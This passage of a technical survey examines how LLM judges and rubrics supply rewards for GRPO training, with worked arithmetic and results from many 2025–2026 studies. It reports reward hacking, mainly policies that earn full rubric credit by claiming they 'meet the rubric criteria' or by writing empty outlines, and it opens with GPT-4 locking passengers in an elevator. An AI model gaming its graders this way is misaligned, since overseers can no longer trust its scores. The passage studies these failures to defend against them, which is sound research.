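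In the story, an earlier passenger has told the robot that a deadly virus is spreading and that the government has ordered everyone to stay where they are. A couple who seem not to know this get in and insist on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement might do more harm than good.

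A judge could approve of the locked doors by reading the First Law according to its purpose, which is to keep people safe. The virus kills, the couple don't know the danger, and they could infect others. If the robot takes them down, it allows harm it could have prevented, so the First Law overrides their order.

A judge who keeps closer to the text could reach the opposite verdict. The robot's only evidence of the lockdown is a passenger's claim, and nothing shows that anyone in the lobby is infected. Taking the couple down and warning them on the way injures nobody, whereas locking them in a small elevator might. On this reading, obeying the couple doesn't conflict with the First Law, so the Second Law requires it.

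Suppose a policy writes two answers, one that locks the doors and one that gives the warning. The first judge might score them 8 and 3, and the second 3 and 8. If these are the only answers in the group, GRPO gives the locked doors an advantage of +1 under the first judge and −1 under the second, so the same principle would train opposite behaviour. Either judge could still give a steady signal if it kept to one reading, but a judge that switched between the two would add noise to the update.

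### How often judges disagree

To find out how common such disagreements are, He and colleagues took 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude and reworded each as a rule beginning "Your response must". Five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then judged whether answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers used the rules only in the judges' prompts and did not train a policy on the verdicts.

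They measured disagreement by entropy. For one answer and one rule, this is

D = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

where P(v) is the share of judges who give verdict v, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If all five judges agree, D is 0. If they split four to one it is 0.72, and if they split three to two it is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for two verdicts.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations, and for two of those, in more than 85%. One of the two requires the response to recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. The other requires it to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is close to one of the nine questions that Kundu and colleagues used to train a preference model.

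That figure probably overstates the problem with using such a sentence as a reward, because a single dissenting judge is enough for a conversation to count toward it. The form of the rule also invites disagreement, since most everyday answers express no desires at all. If a user asks for a pancake recipe, one judge could pass the answer because it shows no improper desire, and another could fail it because it shows no desire to benefit humanity. Kundu and colleagues asked their judge which of two answers was better, so it did not have to decide whether an answer that expresses no desires follows the rule.

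He and colleagues also tested whether the models tend to read rules broadly or narrowly. They compared each model's ordinary verdict with its verdicts when told to read the rule broadly, by its purpose, or narrowly, by its text. Where those two readings led to opposite verdicts, the ordinary verdicts of all five models usually matched the broad one. For a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, they always did. But most of the models favored the narrow reading of a rule against harming or offending non-Western cultures. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will read every principle equally broadly.

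Two measures reduced the disagreement. The first was to tell the judges how to interpret a rule, using one of 12 strategies adapted from legal practice. The researchers tested this with 5,000 conversations on the five rules that had divided the panel most. Judges given no strategy disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on every rule. Many strategies helped with a rule about not making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

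The second measure was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced less disagreement. In one version, they trained the small model with GRPO and added a reward for staying close to the original text. Here they measured disagreement among 12 copies of one judge, each following a different strategy, rather than among different models. The five rules were those on which these copies had disagreed most. Seven people checked the new wordings, and for each wording in the table, most of the seven saw no substantial change in meaning.

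| Subject of the rule | Original demand | Revised demand | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Contain nothing that violates | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.413 | 0.033 |
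| Long-term risks for humanity | Minimize | Prioritize actions that reduce | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The revised rules are still one sentence long, so a terse rule does not have to be ambiguous. However, the first three changed from a duty into a prohibition, although most of the checkers thought otherwise. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so the judges now agree about it, but the rule requires less. The last two no longer say "minimize", which didn't specify how much was enough. Entropy is also just as low when every judge passes every answer, or fails every answer, as when they agree on which answers are good, so these figures don't show that the revised rules would be better rewards. He and colleagues warn that consistent judgments may still differ from what a rule's writer intended.

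### What a short constitution adds to a prompt

Researchers can also see how much a judge contributes by keeping the principle and changing what the judge treats as good. The robot-constitution research introduced earlier did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers gave the model a description of a situation, sometimes with a picture, and a proposed action, such as leaving a kitchen with the stove on. The model then judged whether the action violated a constitution in its prompt. The researchers compared its verdicts with people's views on whether the action was undesirable, and called the rate of agreement "alignment".

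In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, the model reached 86.3% alignment in normal use with the constitution "Do no harm" and 83.6% with no constitution. The researchers point out that the high score may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution, which contains very little information. The 2.7-point gap is also hard to interpret because, without a constitution to violate, the model had to judge whether the action was desirable, which is a vaguer question.

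The researchers then told the model that its common sense was inverted, so that it should call good things bad and bad things good, while still following its constitution strictly. A companion study, *SciFi-Benchmark*, ran the same test on dilemmas inspired by science fiction. It used 189 possible responses on which all the human raters had agreed:

| Constitution in the prompt | Length in characters | Alignment, normal | Alignment, inverted |
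|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Nine principles about humanity | 559 | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 generated rules | 17,232 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amendment | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

In normal use, the constitutions give almost the same results. Once the model's idea of good is inverted, the single sentence does worse than guessing, while the nine principles keep most of their effect. This makes sense because the single sentence relies on the word "best", which the judge has to interpret. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" doesn't depend on an idea of goodness, so the inversion affects it less.

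Short constitutions generally lost more than long ones, but what a constitution specifies seems to matter more than its length. On the robot benchmark, Asimov's Three Laws scored 65.1% under inversion. After ten rounds of automatic amendment, they were three times as long and scored 54.0%. A 77-character constitution scored 66.8%, while one with 32 rules and almost 3,000 characters scored 58.4%.

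These results all come from prompting, without training, so they don't show whether a policy would learn better from a long constitution than from a short one. A judge in ordinary training is also unlikely to have inverted values. But the results suggest that a short principle can do little to correct a judge that starts with the wrong values.

### When the judge writes its standards

Many judges first write more specific standards for the question at hand and then score the answer against them, so a reader can see how the judge has filled in the principle. According to *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a 2026 ICML paper, a judge that reads the answer before writing its standards tends to adjust them to favour that answer. The paper calls this problem principle drift. During training, the policy learns to exploit it with showy or evasive answers.

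Suppose one answer to the driver's daughter is a warm letter with no practical advice, and another is a dry list of places that test older drivers. After reading the letter, the judge might write that a good answer shows compassion, and give it a 9. After reading the list, it might write that a good answer is practical, and give that a 9 too. Each score looks reasonable by its own standard, but the two scores measure different things. GRPO compares them anyway, and because they are equal, the comparison gives the model no training signal to prefer one answer over the other.

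The remedy is to have the judge write its standards before it sees any answer. *IP-GRM for Creative Writing*, a page of models and data released with the paper, describes how the judge first writes these standards, called principles (P), from the question (Q) alone, then uses Q and P to score an answer (R). Given the question, the principles carry no information about the answer: I(P; R | Q) = 0. The judge can also reuse the same principles for every answer in a GRPO group, which saves computation and, more importantly, puts all the answers on the same scale. For the daughter's question, the principles might require both compassion and practical advice, and the letter could then score 5 and the list 7.

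The researchers used a 16-billion-parameter judge of this kind as a direct reward to train an 8-billion-parameter model for creative writing with GRPO. They report that models trained with their method were more stable during training, much harder to push into gaming the judge, and noticeably better at creative writing, safety and reasoning tasks. The paper's lay summary gives no numbers for these gains, so it is better evidence of their direction than of their size. Because all the answers in a group are judged by the same set of standards, a bad set makes the judge misjudge every answer in the same way.

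Standards written from the question alone can also miss features specific to an answer, such as an invented quotation. *RightDiff* (2026) addresses this for judges that compare two answers. To create training examples, a teacher model first lists the important differences between the answers, then writes criteria from that list without access to the answers. Each criterion must correspond to a listed difference and must not reveal which answer the teacher prefers. The teacher sees the answers again only for the final verdict, when it can no longer change the criteria. The reason for this procedure is much the same as for the ICML method. A model that can see both answers often invents criteria to defend a preference it already has.

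Standards fixed in advance can still be imprecise. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge checks answers against hard rules and also scores them out of 100 against more general principles. The two answers tied on the hard rules in 41–42% of the pairs tested. In those pairs, the judge's scores on the general principles were higher for the better answer 58–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These pairs were probably harder than the rest, since the hard rules had not separated them, but a policy rewarded on them would still often learn from the wrong answer.

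### Judges trained to follow a principle

An ordinary judge has learned a general idea of a good answer and may fall back on it regardless of its prompt. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a judge trained to follow any principle it receives. In training, the judge reads a principle, a question and several answers, then scores the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its scores match a reference ranking for that principle. The same answers rank differently under a principle that favours brevity than under one that favours detail, so the judge can't do well by applying one fixed standard.

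On a benchmark built to test this skill, the judge performed about as well as GPT-4.1, a much more general OpenAI model. The researchers also compared ways of writing principles and found that principles generally produced better rewards when they set clear priorities among their aims and organized them into rules. "Do what's best for humanity" does neither, so the judge would still have to decide, for instance, how to weigh the father's independence against the safety of other drivers.

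*RewardAnything* includes a case study in which such a judge, guided only by written principles, supplied the reward for training a policy. Developers who want different behaviour can then edit the principle instead of collecting new human preferences. The case study is closer to the loop in the driving example than the prompting tests are, because it uses principles directly as a reward. But a judge that follows clear instructions well may not be good at filling in the priorities that a vague sentence leaves out.

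Human labels can supply some of that missing content. *RLBFF* (2025) describes reward models trained on about 33,000 principles, of which 1,414 are distinct. More than half are a single word, such as "clarity", and hardly any are longer than five words. People marked whether answers satisfied the principles, so a reward model learns what "clarity" requires from many marked examples as well as from its pretraining. The paper's benchmark for such models uses cases in which three annotators agreed and only one of the two answers satisfied the principle. A judge that compares answers gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the answers in both orders. This is a fair test for a word like "clarity", because people can often agree on whether an answer is clear. For a principle about the good of humanity, requiring unanimous agreement would probably exclude many of the cases in which the judge's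 interpretation matters most.

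## When does a judge's score stop giving a stable training signal?

A judge can interpret a principle sensibly and still supply a poor reward. GRPO learns only from differences between the scores in a group of answers to the same prompt, and those differences can be mostly noise or disappear. The arithmetic below applies to any judge that gives each answer a number, including one that works from a single-sentence principle. The experiments used rubrics, preference models or rewards without a judge, so we can only infer how their results apply to single-sentence principles.

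### How a one-point difference becomes a full-size update

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the daughter's question about her father's driving, and the judge gives seven of them a 7 and one an 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the answer that scored 8 gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. For another question, the judge gives seven answers a 2 and one a 9. The mean is 2.875 and the standard deviation is about 2.32. The gap between the scores is seven times as large, but the advantages are the same because the standard deviation they are divided by is also seven times as large.

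The same thing happens in groups of other sizes. When one of G answers scores higher than the rest and the rest are tied, its advantage is √(G − 1), however small the gap. With 16 answers, that is 3.87. More generally, the squared advantages in a group add up to G unless every score is the same, so any difference in scores gives the group a full-size effect on the policy, while a group with identical scores has no effect.

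This makes small inconsistencies in the judge's scores harmful. Suppose all eight answers in a group deserve a 7, but the judge gives each one an 8 with 5% probability. About 34% of such groups will contain at least one 8. Those groups should produce no update, but they push the policy as hard as a group with a seven-point gap.

If the stray 8s are random, their effects largely cancel over many prompts, though they make learning slower and less steady. But if a reassuring last line doubles the chance of a stray 8, the policy will gradually learn to write reassuring last lines, even though the judge almost always gives an answer the same score with or without one.

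### How noisy are judges?

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus a random error, and points out that the error can reverse the sign of an advantage. For example, if an answer's true reward is one standard deviation above the average of its group of eight, and the errors are independent, normally distributed and as spread out as the true rewards, the answer gets a negative advantage about 14% of the time. Training then makes this good answer less likely. If the errors are twice as spread out, this happens about 30% of the time.

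Some judges are much steadier than that. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) had a judge evaluate each of 10 pieces of reasoning 10 times. Its yes-or-no verdicts on specific criteria agreed at a rate of 0.983. But a judge would probably be less consistent when deciding whether some advice deserves a 7 or an 8 for serving humanity.

A developer can measure a judge's stability before training by scoring the same answers repeatedly and comparing the variance of each answer's scores with the spread between different answers to the same prompt (*Thomson*, 2026). If the two are similar, the reward is mostly noise. This check takes few resources and works for any judge, but it measures only consistency, so it does not replace expert review.

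A rubric has a possible advantage here, because errors on separate criteria can partly cancel. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives a formula for this. If the errors are independent and equally large, combining the criteria divides the variance of the error by

M_eff = (Σ w_j)² / Σ w_j²

where w_j is the weight of criterion j. For M equally weighted criteria, M_eff is simply M. For the three criteria in the driving rubric, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, it is about 2.5. A judge that gives one overall score gets no such reduction. The formula is only a rule of thumb, since a judge that falls for a confident tone may do so on every criterion. Combining criteria also shrinks the real differences between answers, unless good answers tend to do well on several criteria at once.

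### Averaging and comparing scores

Scoring each answer several times and taking the average ranks the answers more reliably when they really differ in quality, but it can produce more updates from noise when they don't. Suppose the judge in the earlier example scores each answer four times. A single stray 8 now raises an answer's average only to 7.25, but after division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is still +2.65. Exact ties also become rarer, because each group has 32 chances for a stray score instead of eight. About 81% of the groups now produce an update, up from 34%. The probability-weighted scores that Lee and colleagues used have the same drawback, since they turn ties into tiny differences.

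*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a severe case from a model trained to recommend items. The reward was the share of responders who had named an item. If one list in a group contained an item that only one of 40 responders had named, and the other lists contained none, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. In one run, the model's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The paper calls this a worst case because a different model, with the same reward and a control on length, trained normally.

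Another problem with averaging judges' scores is that some judges are better than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific rubrics and found that the results depended substantially on which of five judges they used. A plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best individual judge. They then gave more weight to confident judges and left answers out of the update when the judges disagreed strongly, which beat every individual judge on both benchmarks. With a one-sentence principle, leaving out disputed answers might exclude a great many, since the judges studied by He and colleagues often disagreed about "humanity's benefit". Those may also be the answers the policy most needs to learn from.

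A judge can also compare answers directly, which helps when two answers would both get a 7 but one is visibly better. Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) needed fewer judgments because it compared each answer only with a single reference answer, which the current policy wrote by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the answer being scored earned half a point for each win.

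If a judge always prefers whichever answer comes first, every answer earns 0.5, so the bias produces a tie instead of a false ranking. The reference answer also improves as the policy does, which should make it harder for all the answers to reach the top of the scale. However, the only possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so many answers will still tie. Xu and colleagues gave their judge a rubric, but the method could in theory use a one-sentence principle instead.

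Converting scores into comparisons doesn't by itself solve the problem of noise. If the judge gives seven answers a 7 and one an 8, the 8 wins all its comparisons, just as a 9 would against seven 2s, so the size of the gap is again lost. The conversion may still help against reward hacking. In an image-generation experiment, *Pref-GRPO* (2025) kept the same reward model but replaced its scores with win rates, and the policy drifted much less towards dark images.

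### Leaving out the division

A more direct remedy is to subtract the mean and stop there, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the main difference between these three training methods. The effect on the earlier examples is large:

| Scores in the group | Best answer, with division | Other answers, with division | Best answer, without division | Other answers, without division |
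|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 7s and one 7.25 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Seven 7s and one 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.88 | −0.13 |
| Seven 2s and one 9 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +6.13 | −0.88 |

Without the division, a seven-point gap counts seven times as much as a one-point gap, and averaging repeated scores reduces the effect of a stray 8 as intended.

The best evidence for leaving out the division with a learned reward comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). When a preference model supplied the reward, this change improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. This fits the paper's explanation that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together.

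The division can distort the goal of training even when there is no judge. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to forecast events using rewards that should be highest, on average, when the model reports honest probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became too extreme and scored progressively worse, although its first choice was right about as often. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so its experiments compute advantages without the division.

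If scores aren't divided by their spread within each group, and a judge uses the whole scale for medical questions but gives nearly every poem a 7 or an 8, the medical questions will dominate training. A compromise is to divide by the spread across the whole batch of prompts. This kept the averaged reward improving in the recommendation experiments, although dividing within each group also helped one of the smaller models. A one-sentence judge's scores are likely to be noisy and close together, so leaving out the division or using the whole batch seems the safer starting point, but these studies did not test such a judge.

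### When every answer gets the same score

None of these changes helps if the scores are identical. Scores are saturated when nearly all sampled answers receive the same score, so that it no longer ranks them. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures saturation by the share of pairs within a group that have equal rewards and by the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. A group with seven 10s and one 9 has 21 tied pairs out of 28, or 75%, but doesn't count as a uniform group. If advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the nearly perfect answer that scored 9 gets an advantage of −2.65.

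Scores can saturate either because the policy's answers have become so similar that none is much better than the others, or because the judge fails to detect differences that a careful reader would notice. The scores look the same in both cases, so someone has to read the answers to find the cause. A very strict standard can also produce ties at the bottom of the scale.

When the judge is the only source of reward, a uniform group teaches the policy nothing. If training includes a KL penalty, the penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, prove a related result for a reward that combines a judge with a test of correctness. In their system, one model writes a piece of reasoning, and a second, unchanging model uses it to solve a mathematics or programming problem. Let q_i be the second model's chance of success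 with reasoning i, and q_0 its chance with no reasoning. If the judge gives reasoning i a score of s_i, the expected reward is

0.5 q_i + 0.5 s_i (q_i − q_0)

Now suppose the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score c. The expected reward becomes

0.5 (1 + c) q_i − 0.5 c q_0

The last term is the same for the whole group, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor 0.5 (1 + c) is positive, so it doesn't change the order. The ranking of the reasoning therefore depends only on the chance of success, and not on the judge.

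Han and colleagues prompted a 7-billion-parameter model to score reasoning against a five-part rubric, and it gave a perfect score to 573 of 600 samples. Training with this judge led to an average of 51.5% on programming tests, compared with 52.3% when the reward came only from the tests of correctness. Training with a scorer they had taught to tell sound reasoning from subtly flawed reasoning on the same problem led to 54.9%. The prompted judge was a small model, but its scores saturated even with a detailed rubric. A single-sentence principle would probably make such a judge even less likely to deduct points.

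### Full marks for claiming to be right

A judge's scores can also separate answers well at first, then saturate as the policy changes. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) trained models on health and science questions, each with its own rubric. A 32-billion-parameter judge set the reward by checking each answer against the rubric. In the baseline method, a larger teacher model wrote answers while seeing the rubric, and the policy learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began.

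After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on the science questions, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of questions. In a batch of 512, the rubric score therefore could not distinguish between the answers to about 211 questions, although a penalty for excessive length could still separate them.

Many of these answers were not good. One question required a derivation in statistical physics. An answer that only described the derivation, and added that it "meets the rubric criteria", received a perfect score, while an answer from the researchers' alternative method that gave formulas received 0.648. A search for phrases like "meets the rubric criteria" flagged 75.2% of the baseline's answers. When the researchers had the same judge rescore the flagged answers, told to quote evidence and ignore bare claims, the baseline's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

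The researchers suspect that the habit began with the teacher. They had instructed it to maximize its rubric score, so some of its answers may have included claims of success, which the policy imitated and reinforcement learning then rewarded. In a separate run without that instruction, the policy learned to write outlines of an answer, with items such as "Discuss the performance implications", and the judge gave these full credit too.

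To fix this, Wang and colleagues propose changing the stage before reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer, and at each token the teacher is given the question, the rubric and the answer so far, and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The policy learns to match these probabilities without access to the rubric. This is called on-policy distillation because the policy being trained generates the text. Reinforcement learning on the rubric reward then proceeds as before.

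With this preparation, the search flagged only 1.7% of answers after 600 steps, and the stricter scoring lowered the average only from 0.894 to 0.889. The policy also kept a wider range of possible next words than one that had imitated finished answers, and it was less prone to collapse during reinforcement learning. In a final evaluation, another judge used stricter instructions to grade models with 7 billion parameters:

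| Questions | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.607 | 0.673 |
| Research | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Science | 0.815 | 0.829 |

The gap on science questions is surprisingly small given the fall to 0.404. The two evaluations used different judges and different answers, so they need not agree, but the small gap is a reason not to treat 0.404 as typical of the baseline. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many groups were tied under their own method. Its average score was higher than the baseline's, so it may have had just as many ties, but among better answers.

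These findings come from studies of rubrics. A policy trained on a one-sentence principle could learn a similar trick, such as ending every answer with a claim that it serves humanity, but the findings don't show whether a judge would reward this. The remedy would also be harder to use, because a teacher given only "do what's best for humanity" has much less information to pass on than one given a list of what the answer should contain.

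### Keeping a long run stable

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, tried to prevent several of these problems at once while training a model to answer questions about images. Where possible, the judge only extracts a value from the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program checks it. The judge doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. For criteria that a program can't check, the judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers also trained the judge beforehand, which raised its accuracy on individual criteria from 71.7% to 95.0%.

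One method stretches bunched scores within each group. If a program measures how closely a copied text matches the original, for example, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten might both score above 0.9. Suppose three answers score 0.91, 0.94 and 0.99, all above the threshold for success. The method stretches these scores to 0.5, 0.69 and 1. If every answer falls below the threshold, the stretched scores run only from 0 to 0.5, so even the best answer gets at most half credit.

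Stretching the scores is useful when a reward combines several criteria, because a criterion with bunched scores would otherwise hardly affect the total. It would have no effect for a judge that gives a single overall score, because GRPO's usual division already rescales the scores in each group. Stretching also magnifies noise, which is a bigger problem for a judge's scores than for a program's measurements.

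Another of their measures would be easy to use with a one-sentence judge. Before training, the model answered each question eight times, and they kept only the questions on which at least one answer failed an essential criterion. In one dataset, this cut the number of questions from 38,870 to 9,551 and lowered the model's average starting score from 0.82 to 0.42, which left much more room for answers to differ.

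Yu and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps and tested the model every 100 steps on 15 benchmarks. Performance on many benchmarks rose early and then levelled off or fell when the reward depended only on the final answer. It usually held steady or kept improving for longer with the rubric reward. The best checkpoints averaged 77.7 to 78.2 with the rubric reward and 76.4 to 77.4 with the final-answer reward, depending on the training data. The model averaged 73.5 before training.

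This is encouraging evidence that a carefully built rubric can sustain a long run, but it doesn't show that a rubric is more stable than a judge's overall impression, because the baseline had no such judge. The comparison also doesn't show which of the measures was responsible. Results still varied noticeably between checkpoints, which the researchers list as a limitation.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

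Some systems train the judge as well as the policy, which adds another source of instability. Xu and colleagues trained one model to write a rubric for each question and another, the judge, to compare two answers using that rubric. Both earned a reward when the judge chose the answer that the training data marked as better. If both models change at once, neither has a steady target. When the judge makes a mistake, the rubric may be at fault, or the judge may not have learned to use that kind of rubric yet.

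The researchers therefore train the rubric writer and the judge in turn. Both start by imitating examples. The judge then learns, using one stored rubric per question, while the writer stays fixed. Next, the writer learns while the judge stays fixed, and the cycle repeats.

Their justification is a calculation of how noisy the updates are. Let p(r) be the chance that the judge chooses correctly with rubric r, and let u(r) be the direction in which the writer's parameters must move to make that rubric more likely. The variance of the writer's update is

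E[p(r)(1 − p(r)) ‖u(r)‖²] + Var(p(r) u(r))

The first term comes from the judge's unreliability. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when the judge is right half the time to 0.09 when it is right 90% of the time, which is a good reason to train the judge first. The second term arises because different rubrics push the writer's updates in different directions. The judge's update has no such term when its rubric is fixed. Xu and colleagues prove that the writer's updates are noisier than the judge's early in training, but the proof assumes that the writer's gradients are large enough relative to the judge's.

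Training the writer first instead of the judge lowered average accuracy across a set of benchmarks from 74.8 to 72.4, and accuracy on a test of precise instruction following from 41.9 to 24.4. This supports training the judge first. But both versions trained the models in turn, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse simultaneous training would be.

A judge with fixed parameters and a fixed one-sentence principle avoids this problem. The problem could return if developers let the judge write its own standards for each question and kept training it alongside the policy.

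### Using the rubric without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge from training. It uses two copies of the same model. One stays frozen and sees the question and its rubric, while the other, the student, sees only the question. The student writes an answer and, at each token, learns to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities. This resembles the preparatory stage of Wang and colleagues, but it needs no larger teacher and no reinforcement learning afterwards.

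The method has no scores, so it has no ties to break or small differences to magnify. It also needs only one answer per question at a time, whereas GRPO, with 16 answers per question and five passes through the data, required about a million calls to a judge for the medical questions alone. Across four models, the new method raised average scores by 6.1 percentage points on medical tests and 4.9 on scientific ones, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the researchers treat the two methods as equal.

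When the two older models in the study were trained with GRPO, their scores peaked before the end of training and then slipped, and their answers grew much longer. In an automated check of one model's medical answers, the share of false claims rose from 30.5% to 45.1% with GRPO and to 35.1% with the new method.

With this method, the student cannot improve on its teacher, which is the same model shown the rubric, and it learned only part of what the teacher does. Seeing the rubric raised the models' scores on medical questions by 43 to 46 points, and training transferred about a fifth of that gain. On science questions, the gain was smaller and training transferred about a ninth of it. When Rezaei and colleagues gave GRPO a stronger judge, it scored 39.2 on science, well above the new method's 35.9, and the two were level on medicine.

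In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the judge used for training scored distillation alone below reinforcement learning on all three benchmarks. But under the stricter grading of the final evaluation, distillation alone did better on science questions, so some of reinforcement learning's apparent lead may have come from the training judge giving credit for empty claims.

A developer could try the same approach with "do what's best for humanity" in place of the rubric. Its value would depend on how much adding that sentence to the prompt changes the model's answers, which is easy to test before training. A model that already tries to give helpful, considerate advice might answer the daughter much the same way without it, leaving the student almost nothing to learn.

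## Do many specific criteria train a model better than one general judgement?

A rubric replaces the judge's one broad decision with several narrow ones. These should be easier to make consistently, but a list of criteria can also leave out what matters or draw attention to the wrong things. In a widely cited comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model with and without rubrics.

### The medical and science experiments

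An OpenAI model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) read about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions, each with a reference answer, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Besides essential, important and optional criteria, it wrote "pitfalls", which name mistakes people often make on that question.

One medical question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full correction is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but the recommended dose is only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. One essential criterion requires the formula, and another requires recommending about 150. A judge without a rubric might approve an answer that recommended all 780, since the arithmetic is right. With the rubric, the judge only has to check whether the answer recommends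 about 150. But a doctor who defended a somewhat different dose would also lose the points.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the criteria into a reward in two ways. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weights, as in the earlier driving example. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list, with its labels of importance, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, for 300 steps of GRPO, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In the baseline, the same judge received no criteria and rated "the overall quality of the response" from 1 to 10.

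The best rubric version beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 25 to about 33. Because the baseline rated only general quality, these results don't measure what a rubric adds to a principle like "do what's best for humanity".

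The best version used implicit aggregation, so its reward was still one general judgement, made using the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights for the criteria gave more control but could be brittle.

### How much of the gain comes from the criteria?

The rubrics contained information from the reference answers, which the baseline judge never saw. A smaller experiment helps to separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

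| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, produced 7.8 points of the 12-point improvement. The paper says that even its weakest rubric version significantly surpassed the reference-answer judge, but the gap in the table is only 0.3 points. A further test gives better evidence for criteria. It used rubrics written by different models, none of which saw a reference answer. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9%, so the criteria helped even when the model that wrote them was no larger than the model being trained.

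HealthBench also favours this kind of training because it awards points for meeting listed criteria. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so the policy may have learned some of what that model tends to score highly. The relative gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is a useful check because its questions have right answers.

The gain also varied with the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four judges, rubrics added 4.7 points with the smallest, 2.6 with GPT-4o mini and 0.1 with a 14-billion-parameter model. They conclude that rubrics make results depend less on the judge, but the evidence is weak because scores varied across judges by 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without.

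*ARES* (2026) compares similar rewards, again with the same data and training method. The average score was 49.53 with a judge that gave one overall rating, 51.79 with one general rubric for every question, and 52.69 with a separate rubric for each question. The general rubric therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement that the separate rubrics did. Gunjal and colleagues had less success with a general rubric of four criteria, such as being concise and free of factual errors. They argue that generic criteria miss what a particular question requires. Since the results differ, a developer with a one-sentence principle has reason to try a few general criteria before paying for thousands of separate rubrics.

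### Criteria that make a judge worse

Bad criteria can do more harm than having none. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, measured how often a judge picked the better of two answers. They used 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and about 10,000 pairs from a collection of human preferences called PPE. The judge also wrote the rubrics:

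| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

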